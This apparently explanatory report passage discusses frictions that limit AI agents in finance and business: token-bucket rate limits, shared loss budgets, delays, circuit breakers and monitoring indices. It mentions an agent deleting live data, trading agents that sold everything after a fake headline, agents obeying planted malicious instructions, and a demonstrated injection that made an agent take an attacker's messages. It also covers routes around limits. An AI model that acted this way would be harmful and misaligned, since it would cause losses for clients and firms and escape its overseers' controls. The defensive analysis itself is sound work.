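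Even then, the model does not distinguish between speeds within a day. It treats sales made in one second the same as sales spread over six hours, so it could not reproduce the Flash Crash or test a pause of five seconds or fifteen minutes. It also has no arbitrageurs or bargain hunters who study what the agents are doing. Such traders could buy when the agents oversell, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse, as some did to the portfolio insurers. Kohli's agents also follow fixed formulas and are not language models.

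### Language models with no fast stop

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reviews 15 academic designs for trading agents. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to answer. The model's response time is a remaining source of running friction that slows ordinary trades. In these designs it would also slow the decision to stop, so it lengthens both cycle time and stopping time.

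Seven of the designs have published code, none of which enforces a loss limit or a maximum position outside the model. The code also cannot place real orders, so the limits may be missing partly because it is unfinished research software. Developers who copy a design have to add both the limits and order placement, and Wang and Saxena report that builders already use a few of these designs for agents that trade real money. By September 2026, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts in which agents trade.

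In Wang and Saxena's experiments, three language models each sold an entire holding after reading one fake headline. The models also sold everything after reading the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then put 400 agents that behaved this way into a simulated market for a single share. The headline crashed the price every time, because each agent sold everything in one order and all the orders arrived within one round of decisions. Even without false news, 400 agents whose model tended to sell when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 per cent, about the size of the one in 2010, to 17.3 per cent.

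The American price bands for individual shares never triggered a pause in 300 runs with the fake headline. An automatic freeze that bypassed the model removed the effect, as did hard loss limits outside the model.

The success of loss limits seems to conflict with Kohli's results, where the drawdown rule, a kind of loss limit, helps cause the selling. The difference probably comes from what happens when a client reaches the limit. A limit that blocks an agent's further orders reduces selling, while one that sells the client's shares adds to it. The two simulations also cover different dangers. One share can crash because many agents believe the same false story about it, but a fall across all 20 shares requires a reason for agents to leave the market altogether.

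### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has raised the same concern but has not endorsed a particular brake. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a conference of central bankers on 30 June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026, *Agents of change*). Agents that respond in the same way to the same trigger could make prices more volatile in a crisis, so Breeden asked whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what agents do, as well as whether each firm can control its own agents.

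Breeden said that having a human check every action an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic", which fits the evidence on how people answer permission requests. As a possible alternative, Breeden raised guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty models caused a meltdown. Breeden raised these as research questions, not proposals. The Bank is running simulated markets with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents cause herding.

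Kohli's results suggest that a market-wide halt would come late. The simulation includes one, triggered by a 7 per cent fall, but the agents' extreme losses mostly build up at much smaller falls. Faulty models are only part of the problem, since every risk rule in the simulation works as its designer intended. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee similarly said in November that agents could speed up withdrawals of deposits and investments even if each one works properly.

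Observing the agents may be harder than stopping them. In Kohli's model, the market's ordinary volatility was 19.5 per cent a year without agents and 19.7 per cent when agents managed 15 per cent of the market, so a regulator watching volatility would notice almost nothing. Kohli proposes a warning index based on how much the agents' combined trading swings from day to day, how far trades move prices, and whether agents sell after prices fall. In simulated markets that Kohli had not used to fit the index, it explained 56 per cent of the variation in later extreme losses. The agents' share of the market explained 23 per cent, and the concentration of AI providers explained none. Firms could add up the totals the index needs without revealing any client's trades, but they would first have to know which orders came from agents.

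There is still some time to arrange this, because the committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, Business Quarter reports. In an October survey of British financial firms, 46 per cent of respondents had agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2 per cent had given agents broad autonomy. The committee wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority.

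## Choosing deliberate frictions

The cases so far offer five kinds of deliberate friction for firms and regulators to choose from.

| Friction | Errors it stops best | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate or spending limit | Many wrong actions that nobody has noticed yet | Somebody sets it too high, or it covers each agent but not the group | Genuine bursts of work have to wait |
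| Delay with a chance to cancel | A single wrong action that is hard to undo | Nobody looks during the delay | Every good action waits too |
| Staged rollout | Faulty software changes that cause symptoms quickly | The fault appears only after the last stage | Urgent fixes arrive late |
| Automatic pause | Errors that grow and affect a figure somebody measures | It triggers late, or people rush to act before it | Sound activity stops as well |
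| Human approval | Rare, important mistakes that a person knows enough to spot | People approve by habit | Reviewers' time |

A firm usually needs more than one of these frictions. PocketOS's agent deleted the live data with a single command, so a limit on the number of commands would not have stopped it, but a 48-hour delay would have saved the data. At Knight, the damage came from the number of orders. Nobody could have reviewed all 4 million one by one, but a limit on total exposure would have stopped them.

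### Growing errors and permanent actions

The choice of friction depends largely on whether an error compounds and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose an automatic pause triggers at a loss of $10,000, but the loss figures arrive five minutes late. If a fault loses $1,000 a minute, the true loss at the pause is $15,000. If the loss doubles every minute, it is $320,000. The firm has lost that money unless it can reverse the payments, which would still take a lot of work. A rate limit doesn't use loss figures, so the delay doesn't weaken it.

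| | Repeating error | Compounding error |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the firm can undo | Rate limit, with records for reversing the actions | Automatic pause, with a rate limit in case it triggers late |
| Actions the firm cannot undo | Spending limit, with a delay before large actions | Spending limit shared by all agents, with a delay before large actions and a pause only as backup |

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) likewise favours checks before an action over checks after it when the harm may be permanent. It adds that filtering an agent's actions at runtime usually cannot make up for a vague task and broad tool access.

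Nagaraj and Lee (2026) reach a much stronger conclusion in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. In their mathematical model, no amount of monitoring or intervention changes the chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and only measures taken in advance reduce it. This conclusion follows closely from the model's assumption that review cannot intercept the irreversible action.

People can often change how easily an action can be reversed. Railway made deletions reversible for 48 hours by delaying them. A purchase is easy to cancel until the supplier ships the goods or hires subcontractors, so the delay has to come before the supplier starts work. Reid and colleagues suggest a clearance period for this, and suggest that both sides' agents first exchange a structured statement of the terms so the people responsible have something definite to check.

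Human approval suits actions that are permanent, large and rare, because people refuse fewer dangerous requests as requests accumulate, as Anthropic found in its experiment. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. If a person can properly judge 40 payments a day, the agents may submit only 40, so the reviewer's capacity becomes a rate limit. Reid and colleagues would also plant known errors among the requests to measure how many reviewers catch.

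### The token bucket

Many rate limits use a method called a token bucket. The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Each action uses up one token, and when none are left, further actions wait or fail. An agent that has been idle can take b actions at once, but in any period of t minutes it can take at most

b + r × t

actions. Suppose a customer-service agent may pay refunds of up to $200, with b = 20 and r = 2. It starts paying refunds that nobody is owed, and a person stops it after 30 minutes. The most it can lose is

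$200 × (20 + 2 × 30) = $16,000

The cap applies regardless of what caused the error or how fast the agent works. If the agent pays one wrong refund in the first minute and doubles that number every minute, it empties the token bucket in the fifth minute. After that it can pay only two refunds a minute, so the errors continue at a steady rate instead of growing.

Halving the stopping time to 15 minutes lowers the cap to $10,000. But if the error starts at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 6 a.m. on Monday, the bucket allows 7,220 refunds, worth $1.44 million. A second limit of 200 refunds per calendar day would reduce that to 800 refunds, or $160,000.

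Some customers with valid claims have to wait when many claim at once. If a faulty product leads 300 people to ask for refunds at the same moment, the first 20 get their money immediately and the last waits 140 minutes. A larger reserve would shorten the wait but raise the possible loss.

A bucket that counts actions limits losses only if each action has a maximum size. If the agent could pay refunds of up to $5,000, the same bucket would allow a loss of $400,000 in half an hour. The firm can instead count dollars, with a reserve of $4,000 and a refill of $400 a minute. That restores the $16,000 cap for refunds of any size, and an agent cannot evade it by splitting a large payment into small ones.

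### A limit shared by many agents

A thousand such agents, each within its own limit, could lose $16 million in 30 minutes. They might well all go wrong at once, for example if somebody uploads a refund policy containing an error. A shared bucket with a reserve of 500 refunds and a refill of 150 a minute would cap the loss in that time at $1 million. If the agents normally pay about 100 refunds a minute in total, this shared limit would rarely delay ordinary work.

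*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulated this problem with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, within a rate limit, for a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. A warning of rising prices then gave all the agents a reason to buy at once. Their individual limits allowed every order, but the amount the company could not recover averaged 2.4 times what it had agreed to risk. With ten agents, the individual limits were enough, but with 1,000, the overrun reached 48 times the agreed risk.

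The researchers then added a shared budget. Before each order, software outside the agents' control estimated how much of the money the company might not recover, added this to a running total, and blocked the order if the total would exceed the budget. The company stayed within its limit in all 300 runs. An automatic pause based on observed losses did worse because the orders were already final. Losses reached 1.03 times the limit when loss figures arrived immediately and 2.2 times when they arrived late.

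The shared budget let through only 14 per cent of the legitimate purchases in the rush, and later orders had to wait until the budget was renewed. A shared budget also lets one faulty group of agents use up everyone's allowance. In one test, this cut another group's completed work to 48 per cent. Giving each group its own smaller budget raised it to 89 per cent.

The budget depends on accurate estimates of what the company can recover. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charged half the correct amount against it, losses exceeded the limit in 32 per cent of runs. In another test, the event that triggered the buying also cut the recoverable share of each order from 75 to 25 per cent. Losses then exceeded the limit in 59 per cent of runs, even though the running total was still below it. A refund with a fixed maximum is easy to charge against such a budget, but the cost of deleted records or leaked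 data is much harder to estimate.

The simulation assumes that agents respond together, so it cannot show how often they do. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined this using records from public tests of AI agents. When agents doing different jobs encountered the same malicious instruction in a shared resource, 84 per cent of them on average took the same outside action. The attacks were staged, but the result makes the assumption more plausible.

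### Circuit breakers for networks of agents

A company can impose a shared limit only on its own agents. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose circuit breakers for whole networks of agents. They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first emerge from many specialised agents working together.

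In Tomašev and colleagues' account, the network stays sparse while agents are expensive to deploy. If shared standards such as MCP reduce integration friction almost to zero, the network could become complex faster than people build safeguards for it. They come close to calling integration friction an accidental brake, but they present this as a scenario and do not measure it.

One proposal would have agents trade services in a controlled market with guarded links to the outside world. Automatic monitors would check for signs of trouble, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking over a resource. The lowest tier of response would raise transaction costs or impose rate limits on the fastest agents or on one part of the market. The highest tier would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after an analysis had identified the problem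 and, if necessary, people had contained it.

The market's operator could impose all this because every agent would need a registered identity to enter, and the operator could withdraw that identity. The operator would have no power over agents trading elsewhere. Somebody would also have to decide in advance which agents count as essential. A hospital's purchasing agent probably does, but its suppliers' agents and the agents of the suppliers' banks are harder to classify.

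Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and they base their proposal on the stock-market circuit breaker, whose record is mixed. The American halts of March 2020 led to no obvious rush to sell, but China's 2016 rule may have caused one. In simulations, an automatic freeze prevented the crashes that Wang and Saxena produced with a fake headline, but the pause that Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested came too late to stop irreversible purchases. In Kohli's model, the worst losses mostly built up well before a market-wide halt would trigger. Kohli's cap on agents' trading, which acts earlier, reduced extreme losses by itself, and combining it with two other brakes cut them by 63 per cent. The evidence therefore supports the proposal's lower tiers better than its full pause.

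### Transaction delays and monitoring across firms

Reid and colleagues consider a market in which people's agents choose their energy supplier. A small price cut could bring a huge number of agents to one supplier within minutes. If that supplier then raised its price, they would all leave for the next cheapest, which might do the same. Reid and colleagues propose mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the transaction, so that suppliers, regulators and other agents have time to respond. They also propose monitoring the whole population of agents for such mass movements, with tiered circuit breakers that slow or pause them.

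Both measures are for platforms whose members accept common rules. The operator could build the delay into the platform and require members to supply data for the monitoring. On open networks no single operator can halt a spreading failure, and Reid and colleagues note that the legal protection for anyone who ordered a halt is unclear. A regulator could impose delays on the firms it supervises, much as the SEC imposed automatic checks on brokers, but the report makes no policy recommendations.

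The evidence for mandatory delays is thin. Reid and colleagues cite *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions in economics. It explains why copies of the same agent may make the same mistake simultaneously and raises the question of how to intervene, but it does not propose or test a delay.

Wang and Saxena come closer to testing this. In their main experiment, 400 agents crashed the price every time they read the fake headline. When each agent traded on its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, so that orders arrived at different times, 400 agents crashed it in only 13 per cent of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97 per cent. Spreading orders out therefore helps up to a point, but giving every agent the same delay would not spread them, because agents that decide together would still act together. A platform would need to vary the waits at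 random, as programs do when they add jitter to their retries.

A delay can also increase the number of agents who make the same move. Suppose 2,000 agents an hour apply to switch to a cheap supplier, which will raise its price once it has gained 10,000 customers. If switches are immediate, it reaches that number in five hours. If each switch takes 24 hours and the supplier counts only completed switches, it gains its 10,000th customer after 29 hours, by which time 58,000 agents have applied. As in the warehouse example, everyone is acting on old information. The supplier can avoid this by counting pending applications, and the platform can have each agent check the price again before its switch becomes final.

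The evidence for monitoring is somewhat better, since Kohli's warning index predicted extreme losses in simulated markets much better than the agents' market share did. Nobody appears to have tried it on a real platform.

For breakers that protect a shared resource, such as a water supply, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds secret so that agents cannot exploit them. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, because people can rush to act before a threshold is reached only if they know roughly where it is. But firms would find it harder to prepare for a pause, and agents might work out the threshold from earlier pauses.

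### Routes around the limit

People and programs often move where a limit does not apply. In 2010, when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares, sellers could go to other exchanges. At Railway, the two-day delay covered the dashboard but not the API. Reid and colleagues describe how an agent can leave a supervised platform, for example by following a link from another agent. In a demonstration they cite, the security firm Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat channel and take messages from an attacker.

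The usual answer is to put the limit at a point that every route has to pass through. A cap in the refund agent's software fails if the agent finds another way to pay, but a cap on the account that funds the refunds still works. Railway did this when it extended its delay to the API, and regulators did it when they applied price bands for single shares on every exchange. Firms can also restrict their agents to an approved list of tools and services. This answer is convincing inside one company or one regulated market. On the open internet there may be no such point, and a strict limit on one platform could send agents to one with looser limits.

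### Work left half done

An agent moving a customer's savings might sell one fund and be halted before it buys another, leaving the customer in cash while prices rise. Stopping the main agent may also leave other agents running if it has passed part of the job to them.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore want operators to track every task agents delegate, and to have a safe procedure for resuming work if a halt turns out to be unnecessary. Reid and colleagues would pass each shutdown signal on to delegated agents and give those agents a maximum running time in case the signal fails to arrive.

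A limit can avoid most half-finished work if it applies before a task starts. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, an agent reserves part of the budget before acting, confirms the amount when the action goes through, and gets it back after a cancellation. The savings agent could reserve enough for both trades before making the first. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler have not yet tested this full cycle. A pause could similarly block new tasks while agents finish the ones they have begun.

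This gentler stop is wrong when the tasks are the problem. Knight's router would have kept trying to fill its 212 orders indefinitely. Firms also need an immediate stop, and have to accept that it will leave some tasks half-finished. Knight would have been far better off sorting out a few hundred half-filled orders than losing $460 million.

### Losing business to less careful firms

Safety checks can make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may choose one without them. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could start a race to the bottom. Reid and colleagues see the same problem with shared resources, where a firm that tells its agents to hold back soon loses out to firms that do not.

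Suppose a limit costs a firm $100,000 a year in blocked sales and prevents $300,000 a year in expected losses, of which $60,000 would fall on the firm and the rest on others. The limit is worth having overall, but the firm loses $40,000 a year by adopting it. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of cyberattacks, firms spend too little on prevention for this reason, and the shortfall is larger when the harm can spread more widely.

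One reply is that good limits need not be very disruptive. Reserving and confirming an amount in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget took 2.6 millionths of a second, although a real system would need extra time to store the record and coordinate several machines. Blocked business is a bigger drawback than delay, but even a budget half the normal size let through 93 per cent of routine purchases. A firm that would bear most of the damage itself, as Knight did, has good reason to accept this loss of business voluntarily.

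When others would bear most of the damage, a common rule is more dependable. The Market Access Rule required every American broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks, so no broker could win customers by leaving them out. Tomašev and colleagues prefer financial incentives. Agents with a safety certificate could charge more, and a small tax on each interaction between agents would discourage floods of pointless requests. They concede that estimating the costs and risks of complex tasks in advance is hard, which would make certificates difficult to price. The tax would also fall on useful requests.

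### Slowing the people who respond

Friction can hinder the people trying to fix a problem, as Cloudflare's own security controls did in November 2025. Staged rollouts also delay urgent security fixes, and attackers can act during the delay.

A firm can reduce this problem by making it easier to stop an agent than to start one. Anyone on duty could immediately pause an agent, lower its limit or cancel its access, while raising the limit or restarting the agent would require a second person. Security fixes could go through the same stages as other changes but with waits of minutes instead of hours.

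Protective actions also need some friction, because they can do damage themselves, as Cloudflare's untested off switch and AWS's automatic removal of working machines did. Testing the off switch regularly would have been an easy precaution for Cloudflare. AWS has since promised a cap on removals, which would still let its software quickly remove the few machines that are really broken.
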